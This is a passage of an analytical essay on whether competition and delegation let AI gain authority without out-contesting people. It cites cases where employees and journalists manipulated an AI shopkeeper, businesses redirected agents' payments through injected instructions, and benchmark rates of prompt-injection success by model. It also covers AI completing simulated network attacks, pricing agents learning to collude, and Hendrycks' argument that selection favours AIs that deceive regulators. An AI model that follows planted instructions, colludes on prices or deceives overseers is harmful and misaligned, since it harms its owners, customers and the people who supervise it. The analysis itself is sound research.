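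Employees kept finding new tricks. One claimed, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on the chief executive's name, and soon got the shopkeeper to announce that a member of staff was the new chief executive. Another got both agents ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful caused many of these failures, because they made business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. It also says that employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts, so some of the improvement came from fewer attempts rather than better defences.

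The attempt rate rose again when Anthropic let Wall Street Journal journalists try the system. According to a reporter's account in the AI Incident Database, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that the staff had talked it into buying for "marketing purposes". The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an automatically written entry in its list of AI incidents, puts the losses above $1,000.

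The newsroom is a poor guide to how often customers would attack an ordinary shop, because Anthropic had invited the journalists to look for weaknesses and they risked neither prosecution nor their jobs. It is more useful as evidence of how often attacks succeed, at least against models of late 2025. People who kept trying usually got something. A system that could make a profit when customers acted in good faith could still lose nearly everything when they tried to exploit it.

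Members of the public have also exploited companies' AI systems, which can lead a company to stop using AI for a task or to use it more narrowly. In December 2023, a visitor to a Californian Chevrolet dealer's website told its chatbot to agree with everything he said, then got it to accept one dollar for a large new car. The dealer took the chatbot down but did not hand over the car. The chatbot had no authority to complete the sale, so its failure only caused the dealer some embarrassment. An agent with that authority might have lost the dealer a car. Taco Bell had voice AI at more than 500 drive-throughs when videos spread of customers playing with it, including one who ordered 18,000 cups of water. The chain told the Wall Street Journal in August 2025 that it was reconsidering where to use the system, and suggested that people might do better at busy restaurants.

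### Electronic trading

In financial markets, firms handed decisions to software because it does better against opponents than people do. A firm that offers to buy and sell shares must change its prices when news arrives, before a faster competitor trades at the old ones. Both sides react within a small fraction of a second, so a human trader who approved each order would lose nearly every such race.

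The exploitation loss, *x*, counts only what outsiders take beyond what they would have taken from human staff, so it can be negative. If faster rivals take $5 per transaction from a human trader and $1 from the software, *x* is −$4, and the contest itself is a reason to delegate. In this case, doubts about AI's adversarial skill would wrongly count against delegating.

Trading software also has weaknesses. In 2015 a jury in Chicago convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing, which means misleading others about demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program placed large orders of this kind, and prices moved in his favour when other traders and their programs reacted. Trading firms did not respond by giving the work back to people. Lawmakers had already banned spoofing, and exchanges watch for it, so firms do not rely on their software alone to counter it. The worst losses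 can also come from ordinary error rather than deception. In August 2012 a faulty software update cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $440 million in about 45 minutes.

Most of these trading programs have little in common with a system like Claude. They do one narrow task with fixed rules, and their owners can learn from the result of every trade. This fits Barak and Edelman's view that AI does best where people can soon judge the result. The programs' success is no reason to expect the same in a contract negotiation that lasts a year.

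### When agents bargain

In December 2025 Anthropic recruited 69 employees and had Claude interview them about belongings they wanted to sell and things they hoped to buy. Each employee got an AI agent with a budget of $100, and the agents haggled for a week in a marketplace where nobody could intervene. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports that the agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and that the employees then exchanged the actual goods.

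Anthropic also ran three copies of the market for research only. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of getting an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model at the time, or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, both more than a tenth of the average price of about $20. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

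The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated deals by Haiku and by Opus as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed runs, 17 preferred their outcome with Opus and 11 preferred their outcome with Haiku. This matters because a company deciding whether to delegate compares the costs it can see. It will easily notice an empty vending machine, but it won't notice that a supplier charges 10 percent too much on every order unless someone checks prices elsewhere. It may therefore keep delegating at a loss.

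Project Deal has no human negotiators to compare with, so it cannot show whether the employees would have got better prices themselves. The market was also not very adversarial, as Anthropic points out. The participants were colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would not seem like a haggler. But the project does show that one AI system can be the weaker party in a contest with another. A company whose software bargains as well as its old staff did can still lose if its suppliers buy a better model.

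*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a larger artificial market that Microsoft researchers built for experiments of this kind. Some AI agents act for customers and others for businesses, and they search for each other, ask questions, sometimes negotiate, and pay. The researchers invented the customers and businesses so they could measure how good each purchase was and how easily an agent fell for manipulation. The customers' agents tended strongly to accept the first proposal they received. A fast reply gave a business an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as better quality did. A business can therefore win sales from such agents without deceiving them, by learning to answer first.

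The models also differed in how well they resisted manipulation. Claude Sonnet 4 withstood the attempts, but businesses could redirect several other models' payments by slipping instructions into their messages. All of these models are now more than a year old, and a simulated market cannot show how many real businesses would try such manipulation. The results do suggest that an agent can fail because of a habit that makes no difference among honest sellers of similar quality but that other sellers will learn to exploit.

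### How often outsiders can take over an agent's instructions

The businesses that redirected payments used prompt injection. In this kind of attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an invoice, and the system follows them as if they came from its owner. Developers publish more figures on prompt injection than on any other kind of exploitation. They usually give the chance of success for both a single attempt and a series of attempts, because an attacker who fails can try something else.

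The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a model released in November 2025. VentureBeat took its figures for Opus 4.6 from Anthropic's system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model. The security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes the card for Opus 5, which also gives figures for Opus 4.8.

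| Model | What the attackers faced | Success at first attempt | Success in a series | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6 | Agent that operates a screen, no extra safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark of indirect injection | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Schneier |
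| Opus 5 | Same benchmark as Opus 4.8 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Schneier |

Only the last two rows describe the same test, so the table does not measure the rate of improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. Resistance to attacks also depends heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but when it had a screen to operate, attacks succeeded in more than half of the series, even with safeguards Anthropic had added. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in a similar setting, where Opus 5 controlled a web browser, attackers failed in all 129 scenarios.

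The newest card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, says that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test in the document, although it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. These are Anthropic's results for its own products, but an independent comparison by Gray Swan also places the Claude models close to the best. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* relays that 15 different attacks gave an attacker a 2.3 percent chance of success against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and a 94.3 percent chance against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from Nvidia. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

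Differences of this size can determine whether delegation is profitable. If outsiders attack 1 percent of the purchasing company's decisions, each with a series of tries, and take $2,000 when they succeed, a success rate of 2.3 percent costs the company an average of $0.46 per decision, leaving $8.54 of its $9 gain. At 94.3 percent, the average exploitation loss is $18.86, which turns the gain into a net loss of $9.86 per decision and could easily outweigh the savings from using a cheaper model.

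Low rates on these tests do not mean that an agent is hard to cheat in general. A supplier does not need hidden instructions to lie about the quality of steel, and the employees who asked for cheap tungsten cubes did not need them either. The attackers in a benchmark also use only the tricks they know at the time. Criminals can keep looking for new ones, because a model that many companies use is worth the effort.

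### Where AI is the stronger side

AI is already more persuasive than skilled people under some conditions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by researchers at Oxford University, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and elsewhere, with 18,978 conversations. People rated their agreement with a political proposal, exchanged written messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again.

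The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with an unrelated conversation. Professional fundraisers from a firm that had collected money for the same charity raised them by about 7 pence.

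The AI's advantage seems to have come from writing speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, whether or not the claims were true. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

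People paid to chat about policy are much easier to persuade than a purchasing manager with a budget to protect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced negotiators might do better than the people they tested, and that persuasion may work differently face to face. Skill at persuading others also doesn't protect a model from being fooled, so a model that writes excellent sales pitches could still be persuaded by a bad one.

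The study also matters for the calculation because suppliers and fraudsters can use persuasive AI on human buyers. If their messages start costing the company $3 per decision when its staff place the orders, and nothing extra when software does, *x* falls by $3. AI that helps outsiders deceive people could make companies more willing to delegate, even if their own software got no better at resisting tricks.

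Hacking is the other field in which AI has quickly become better at attacking. In The Last Ones, a company network simulated by AISI, an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by May the best result was six in ten, and that a model had also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system in three of ten attempts.

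These networks had no active defenders and lacked some common defensive software, and attackers faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. The results therefore measure how well AI finds and links weaknesses in a system that does not respond, which is a difficult technical task but not a contest as defined here. AISI says it cannot tell from these results whether the model could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add active monitoring and real-time responses to later tests.

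AISI has also tested models on defense. In a two-week exercise, its staff used several models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform, and AISI reports that they found a mistake in the settings that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Here too, nobody fought back during the search. But a company that finds such mistakes first leaves attackers fewer to exploit, so AI's growing technical skill can lower the exploitation loss even if AI never learns to outwit a live opponent.

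### Which work stays with people

Weakness against opponents does little harm where opponents cannot influence what the AI reads. Software that schedules shifts or reconciles a company's own accounts deals mainly with people who share a goal or at least work for the same employer. But even an agent that writes internal software may read code from the public internet, where an outsider can leave instructions for it.

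Companies can also delegate work that involves opponents if they limit how much an opponent can gain from each success. Suppose the purchasing company lets its software commit no more than $200 at a time, so that a successful trick costs a tenth as much as before. Outsiders could then attack 10 percent of its decisions, with the same 30 percent success rate, and the exploitation loss would be no higher than the original $6. Fixed price lists, payment in advance and buying only standardised houses work similarly. These measures leave less to bargain over or expose the AI to fewer clever opponents, without making it a better bargainer.

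These measures help much less when the bargaining is the whole job. In the $500 million acquisition from the last section, the other side tries to get a better price every time, so the attempt rate is effectively 100 percent. If the board's AI gave away even one percent more than a human negotiator, the board would lose far more than it saved in staff time. Large lawsuit settlements and peace negotiations are similar, and a single bad outcome may be impossible to reverse. In such cases, the AI would have to be about as good against opponents as the people it replaced, and there is no good evidence yet that it is. It can still prepare the arguments while a person decides what to accept.

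The strong reading of "AI need not win" therefore fails for work that is open to outsiders. The AI has to do well enough against suppliers, customers and criminals that its owner keeps using it, and that depends partly on its own skill against opponents. But the standard is far lower than the contest objection implies. The purchasing software can lose to fraudsters more often than any human buyer would, and its owner will still keep it as long as the losses stay below $9 per decision. The software also doesn't have to defeat its owner, who benefits when it gets better at resisting other people and then has more reason to trust it with larger sums.

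## Whether competition between firms and states can replace skill in contests

The purchasing company delegates because its managers compare the costs and find delegation cheaper. The managers of a rival company may dislike the idea and keep their human buyers. But if delegation saves money, the company that delegates can lower its prices or open new branches. After enough years, software may do most of the industry's purchasing, even if the managers who refused never change their minds. This process is called competitive selection: organisations that do better grow or are copied, while the others shrink or disappear. AI could gain authority this way even where many people refuse to delegate, without any AI system having to outwit them.

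### Selection without foresight

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that an economy can arrive at a pattern of behaviour that nobody in it planned. He objected to the usual assumption that firms choose whatever maximises their profit, because a firm can't do this when it doesn't know what its choices will lead to. But profitable firms survive and loss-making ones disappear, whatever their reasons for acting as they did. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon everyone still driving is on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight.

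In another of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every employer says in a survey that it won't change the size of its workforce. Firms that happen to use fewer workers per machine still have lower costs, so they are more likely to survive, and the average firm ends up with fewer workers per machine. In the same way, an industry could come to rely on AI for its decisions even if every manager in it truthfully reports having delegated nothing new.

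A firm only needs to do better than its actual rivals. Alchian compares this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A company whose software bargains badly can therefore outgrow rivals that employ human buyers, if those buyers cost more than the bad bargaining does.

Alchian also warned against reading too much into success. He cited the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins, with each pair stopping once the player who won the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years of eight-hour days, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, through luck alone. If thousands of companies hand decisions to AI, a few will probably do very well for reasons that have nothing to do with AI, and their competitors may copy them anyway. Competition also selects only among practices that firms have tried. If no company in an industry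 combines AI with careful human oversight, firms can't learn from the market that this would have worked better.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. He uses the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, where Chrome spread because people preferred it, and Internet Explorer died out although Microsoft had made it hard to avoid. Delegation can meet the conditions too. Companies differ in how much they delegate, they mostly operate as they did the year before, and their profits may depend on how much they delegate.

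In a story Hendrycks labels hypothetical, companies stop checking AI output, then give AI open-ended tasks, access to bank accounts, and the power to hire and fire. Companies and countries that resist lose out to those that don't.

Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will occur, but not how strong it will be. A growth difference of 0.1% satisfies them as well as a difference of 50%. Hendrycks himself writes that his argument makes the risk "a question of degree", so assessing the risk requires estimating that degree.

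### How long selection takes

Let *d* be the share of an industry's output that comes from firms that delegate, and call *d*/(1 − *d*) the odds of delegating. If the output of the delegating firms grows by a factor *G* in a year and the output of the others by a factor *H*, then

odds next year = odds this year × *G*/*H*.

For example, suppose delegating firms produce 5 units out of 100. If their output grows by 10 percent and the other firms' output doesn't grow, they produce 5.5 units the next year while the others still produce 95, so their share rises from 5 percent to about 5.5 percent. To get from 5 percent to 95 percent, the odds must rise from 1/19 to 19, a factor of 361. This takes ln 361 / ln(*G*/*H*) years.

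| How much higher the delegating firms' growth factor is | Years from 5% to 50% | Years from 5% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 297 |
| 10% | 31 | 62 |
| 50% | 7 | 15 |

The purchasing company gives a rough idea of which row is realistic. Suppose it has $100 million in capital, earns $10 million a year with human buyers, and reinvests all of it, so it grows by 10 percent a year. Full delegation adds $900,000 to its yearly earnings, which raises its growth to 10.9 percent. Its growth factor is then only 0.8 percent higher than a rival's with human buyers, so companies like it would need about 720 years to go from 5 to 95 percent of the industry.

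The difference between keeping and dropping human approval is smaller still. A company whose buyers approve every order gains $650,000 instead of $900,000. If the two kinds of company compete on growth alone, those without approval need about 2,600 years to take over. The figures are invented, but they suggest that firms can keep a human check on one task for a very long time without competitors driving them out. Competitive pressure becomes serious only when delegation changes much more of a company's profit. Even if delegation doubled profit from $10 million to $20 million, companies that delegate would need 68 years to take over through reinvestment.

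Investors and customers can speed this up. Investors can supply money that a firm hasn't earned yet, and Kulveit and colleagues expect them to favour AI-driven companies because AI can expand faster than a human workforce. Customers can leave much faster than a rival can build factories. If a company earns two cents on each dollar of sales and a competitor cuts its prices by three percent, the company has to match the cut at a loss or lose its customers. A modest saving can therefore decide who survives in an industry with thin margins and nearly identical products. The hammer maker in the CBS News example was in such an industry, because its customers cared only about price.

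Copying spreads delegation faster than growth does. If one in ten of the remaining firms switches to delegation each year, the share of firms that delegate rises from 5 to 95 percent in 28 years, even if they grow no faster than anyone else. If three in ten switch, it takes about eight years. Alchian expected much copying, because managers who cannot calculate the best course look for whatever successful firms have in common. Imitation also spares them from making their own decision and perhaps being blamed for it later.

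But a manager who copies a competitor makes the same decision as the purchasing company, for a different reason. The software still doesn't have to persuade or defeat the manager. A board can also decline to copy, or reverse course if the results disappoint. Competitive selection removes that choice only to the extent that firms that refuse actually shrink.

### Whether the delegating firms need skill

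Competition can replace skill at beating adversaries when cost advantages are large enough. The purchasing software saved so much on wages that the company gained as long as outsiders took less than $9 per decision. A company with such software can outgrow a rival whose buyers are much better at spotting fraud. That company does win a contest, because it takes business from a rival that is trying to keep it. So the strong reading of "AI need not win", on which no party has to win any contest, is false for competition between firms. But the software doesn't have to be clever, because the company wins through low costs.

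Selection can also depend on skill, because it favors companies that delegate only if delegating makes them grow faster. When outsiders tried to cheat the software in 2 percent of its decisions, the company lost $300,000 a year. It would then grow 9.7 percent a year against its rival's 10, and over fifty years companies like it would fall from 5 percent of the industry to about 4.4. In practice, the managers would probably notice and bring back human approval long before that.

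The two cases can occur in the same industry at different times, since fraudsters have more reason to study purchasing software when more companies use it. Suppose the share of decisions in which someone tries to cheat is 2 percent multiplied by *d*. At the same success rate and damage as before, the exploitation loss is $12 × *d* per decision. The loss is close to zero at first, so delegation spreads. When three-quarters of the industry delegates, the loss reaches $9 and cancels the advantage of delegating. The remaining quarter can keep its human buyers at no disadvantage, and the industry stays mixed until someone makes the software harder to cheat.

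Competition may select for adversarial skill. If some companies use software that loses $12 per decision to outsiders and others use software that loses $1, the companies with the weaker software will shrink or change supplier. The average system in use then becomes harder to exploit, even if no manager understands why. This is a problem for anyone who bases the contest objection on the weaknesses of current AI, because those weaknesses cost companies money and put them at a disadvantage to competitors.

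Developers can correct an AI agent's weaknesses without any firm going bankrupt. They have made prompt injection less successful from one model to the next by testing and retraining, which takes months. But retraining doesn't correct a loss that nobody notices, such as the worse prices that weaker agents got in Anthropic's bargaining experiment. Competition doesn't correct it either if rival firms are losing just as much.

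Selection also requires differences between competitors. If every company in an industry buys the same model, all of them lose to the same trick, and none gains an advantage over the others. Opponents also improve. Hendrycks notes that biological arms races consume resources and often leave a species no better off than its ancestors, because its enemies have evolved too. Purchasing software that resists every trick known today could still lose as much to next year's fraudsters.

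### How strongly markets select

Competition eliminates some inefficient firms but leaves a good deal of inefficiency in place. Chad Syverson reviewed the evidence in *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) and reported that, within a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but such gaps last for years.

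Differences in management are one likely source of these gaps. In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on practices such as setting targets and tracking performance. Better-managed firms were more productive, more profitable and less likely to fail. Yet many badly managed firms survived, especially where competition was weak or where a founding family had passed control to the eldest son. Bloom and other colleagues later gave free management consulting to large Indian textile firms, whose productivity rose by about 17 percent in the first year. The firms had gone years without adopting these practices, often because their owners did not know about them or doubted that they would work.

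A company that insists on human decisions could therefore survive for decades, as badly managed ones do. But the evidence predates AI that can make many managerial decisions, and a company that saves most of its salary costs may gain more than one that only keeps better records.

So far, studies of AI adopters find gains that are small or slow to arrive. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in early 2026 that AI adoption had raised labour productivity by about 4 percent in a sample of more than 12,000 European firms. A one-time gain of that size is useful, but it does not make a firm grow 4 percent faster every year. Kristina McElheran and colleagues found in 2025 that American manufacturers tended to become less productive just after adopting AI for industrial use, and that some early adopters gained later. In a survey of almost 6,000 executives in four countries, published by Ivan Yotzov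 and colleagues in February 2026, more than 80 percent reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected it to add 1.4 percent over the next three.

Using AI agents is closer to delegation than most of what these studies measured. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 participants that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among participants from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent said their organisation was scaling AI agents in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among those from smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22 percent.

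The increase from 27 to 40 percent came from companies that decided to use agents more, not from selection. For selection to explain it, the large firms already scaling agents would have needed a growth factor 80 percent higher than the others' in a single year. Different people answered in each year, and a share of respondents is not a share of output, but no plausible correction would close that gap.

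Their decisions have not yet shown up clearly in profits. In 2026, 37 percent of all respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's profit before interest and taxes to AI, compared with 39 percent in McKinsey's previous survey (Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues, 2025). These figures cover organisations of every size, so they do not show whether the large firms that scaled agents did better than those that didn't. Only about 6 percent of respondents credited AI with 5 percent or more of profit and called its effect significant. In the purchasing example, delegating firms with an advantage of 5 percent of profit would take about 1,300 years to grow from 5 to 95 percent of the industry.

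Tinkoff and colleagues do report gains in particular departments. Among respondents whose organisations use AI in supply chain management, about four in ten said it had lowered costs there over the past year, though mostly by 10 percent or less. About a fifth of respondents said AI's operating costs limited how much they used it. Managers also seem to overestimate how fast change will come, since the share who predicted in 2025 that AI would shrink their workforce was about twice the share who now report that it did.

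Even a clear effect on profits would be weak evidence of selection. If all the firms in an industry save the same amount, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, and no firm gains on another. If AI prevents a loss that every rival is suffering, the firm using it gains an advantage, but a respondent may not count that as a contribution to profit. To measure selection, researchers would have to compare the growth of firms that let AI act with that of similar firms that use the same AI only for advice.

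The fear of falling behind can change what a firm does before it has fallen behind. Anthropic had promised to pause model development if its safeguards fell short, but in February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping while competitors went ahead would help nobody.

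Anthropic was growing quickly at the time, and no rival had come close to driving it out of business. The promise was about developing models rather than how much authority they have, but a company could drop a rule about human approval for the same reason. The people in charge made the change themselves, influenced by what they expected from rivals. Such a decision can come much sooner than the growth model implies. It is also easier to prevent than the slow disappearance of cautious firms, because an executive who believed competitors would also hold back would have less reason to make it.

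### Pricing software that competes less

Software that sets prices for a firm may not need adversarial skill, because it can earn more by avoiding the competition that is supposed to keep prices down. In a 2020 study, Emilio Calvano and colleagues simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs started with no knowledge of the market, tried out prices, and repeated the ones that had earned them money. Nobody told them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

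The programs learned to charge well above the competitive price. If full competition would have earned the sellers $100 and a monopoly would have earned them $200, the programs typically earned between $170 and $190. They kept prices high by retaliating against price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. Cutting the price therefore reduced a program's overall profit.

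The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and a real market would have changed many times in the meantime. Stephanie Assad and colleagues looked for evidence outside the laboratory, at petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available around 2017. They did not know which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from sudden shifts in how a station changed its prices, such as more frequent changes or smaller steps. Profit margins rose at adopting stations that had competitors nearby but not at those without any. In places with just two stations, the first version of the study (2020) found that margins did not change when one station adopted the software and rose 28 percent when both did.

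The pattern fits poorly with a simple account of selection. A station that adopts the software alone gains no margin over its neighbour, so it has no advantage that would help it grow. When both adopt it, they both earn more, and neither drives out the other. Delegation can thus be very profitable without eliminating firms that refuse it. A neighbour who sets prices by hand might even profit from a rival's reluctance to start a price war.

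Sara Fish and colleagues tested language models in a similar setting in 2024. They told agents based on GPT-4 to set prices in a simulated market and seek long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion. The agents soon charged more than competitive prices, and small changes in the wording of the instructions affected how much more. They did not need the long training that Calvano's programs needed. The model is now old and the market was artificial, but a company could write such instructions without realising they would raise prices.

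In these markets, the sellers' software does not beat anyone who is trying to resist it. Retaliating against a rival's price cut takes some ability to respond to an opponent, but far less than negotiating does. Customers pay the higher prices, and each of them has little reason to study how a petrol station sets them. A regulator might resist on the customers' behalf, but the firms' lawyers, rather than the software, would then handle much of the dispute.

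### Whether people breed AI or competition selects it

Hendrycks also expects the AI systems that spread to be selfish, meaning that they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law and another tells its AI not to get caught breaking it. The second AI has every option the first has, plus some illegal ones, so it will usually earn more, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, a company cutting costs will keep a system that has become entangled in its daily operations over one it can easily switch off.

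If Hendrycks is right, competition produces a dangerous kind of adversarial skill. The surviving systems would include those best at deceiving regulators, customers or their own users, even if no developer wanted this.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that he switches between two meanings of natural selection. Lewontin's conditions are also met when a breeder decides which dogs have puppies. Boudry and Friederich accept that blind selection in the wild tends to produce selfish animals, but breeders have produced many docile dogs by keeping aggressive ones from reproducing. They think the outcome depends on who controls reproduction. At present, people decide which AI systems to develop, release and withdraw, and they mostly want helpful ones. Developers have a reason to retrain a system that deceives its users.

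Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition generally makes products more dangerous. Flying became safer while airlines competed, partly because passengers avoid airlines they consider unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as regulators tightened their standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and its developers understand little of how it works, but they don't think either difference would favour selfishness. They add that people bred crops and animals for centuries without knowing about genes.

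Hendrycks anticipated much of this in an appendix. He argues that breeders under competitive pressure have to choose the traits that keep them in business, not just the ones they like. If one breeder removes a profitable kind of selfishness, another may leave it in. A breeder may also be unable to withdraw a system that too many people already depend on. He therefore sees no useful difference between natural and artificial selection in the AI industry.

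Biologists have since joined the dispute. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes their objections to comparing AI with domestic animals. Selecting cows for milk or maize for larger cobs doesn't make them harder to control, but selecting AI for intelligence might. A company can also select a model for docility before release, but websites then select it for holding people's attention, and criminals select it for carrying out attacks.

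Boudry replies that thousands of people with different wishes also bred the many dog breeds, and that a criminal who selects AI for attack is still a breeder. He also points to chess programs, which have become far stronger than any person without becoming harder to control. The chess example is weak because a chess program can only choose moves, whereas a business agent can spend money and write to people. But he is right that a product can be harmful without having escaped anyone's control. He compares attention-seeking AI to cigarettes, which companies designed to be addictive.

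The result of competition depends largely on what buyers can see and want to pay for. Airline passengers hear about crashes and choose accordingly. A company can see that its AI is cheap and fast, but it may not find out that the AI has misled a customer, and may have profited even if it does. The breeders in this market are mostly firms, and what a firm selects for can be bad for everyone else. Hendrycks's reply succeeds to that extent, but it doesn't show that AI will come to resist its owners, because the owners are the breeders and would lose if it did.

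The delegation argument does not require AI to be selfish. Suppose Boudry and Friederich are right that competition makes AI more obedient and reliable each year. Companies that buy it would then have even less reason to pay for human approval. Customers who avoid a dangerous airline protect themselves, but those who avoid a company run by AI do not get a safer product and have little effect on how much influence people keep in general. So the pressures that made flying safer might not slow delegation at all, and could speed it up by making AI more trustworthy.

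### Rivalry between states

States compete too, but defeat rarely removes them now. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal uses the term "state death" for a state's loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. By her account, a state died about every three years on average from 1816 to 1945. Since then, states have very rarely died by conquest. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but an international coalition restored Kuwait's independence within a year.

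A government that keeps people in charge of its tax office is therefore unlikely to disappear because a neighbour uses AI. Inefficient firms can survive for decades, and inefficient governments can survive for longer. But states can lose wealth, territory and influence without disappearing, and a government may copy its rivals to avoid those losses. States also rarely disappear partly because other countries generally refuse to recognise conquests and because governments fear nuclear war. These restraints could weaken, and they might matter less to a country that gained an overwhelming military advantage from AI.

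Armed forces have the strongest reasons both to delegate quickly and to care about adversarial skill. Much of their work resembles a company's, and software that orders spare parts for an air force can be worth having even if it makes mistakes. In combat, though, the aim is to beat an opponent who adapts, and saving on salaries doesn't make up for losing a battle.

People decide too slowly for some kinds of combat. The Phalanx, a gun that the American navy has carried on its ships since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile without human approval. Sailors choose when to switch on this mode. They delegate because of the contest itself, as firms did in electronic trading, since a crew that insisted on approving each shot could lose the ship.

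The same reasoning applies to cheap attack drones in the war in Ukraine. A pilot normally steers such a drone by radio, so the defender jams the signal. Some drones now carry software that keeps following the pilot's chosen target even if the signal is lost. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent.

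An army can make up for some lack of skill with numbers. If a drone costs $500 and hits 15 percent of the time, each hit costs about $3,300, which an army may find acceptable. If software adds $200 to the price and raises the hit rate to 75 percent, each hit costs about $930. The prices are invented, but the rates lie within Bondar's ranges. An army without the software would have to buy five times as many drones, and spend about three and a half times as much, for the same number of hits. The defender will adapt, for example with decoys, nets or smoke, and software that can't tell a wooden tank from a real one will lose much of its advantage.

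A person still picks the target for these drones. Fully autonomous weapons would pick their own targets, and the American military has not ruled them out. A 2023 Pentagon directive calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force but does not require a person to approve every strike. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to allow some uses, including in fully autonomous weapons. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had accepted that such weapons might become critical to national defence but said that current models were not reliable enough for them.

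That dispute was partly about whether the AI was good enough, which matters much less when a company automates its invoices. Weakness against opponents can delay delegation longer in combat than in most other work. But in war, an army can also learn within weeks which drones fail and change the design. Boudry and Friederich point out that weapons developed this way would still count as domesticated, because people decide which ones to build. Domestication would not make them safe, just as it does not make a dog bred for fighting safe for its owner.

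## Organised resistance to delegation and who fights it

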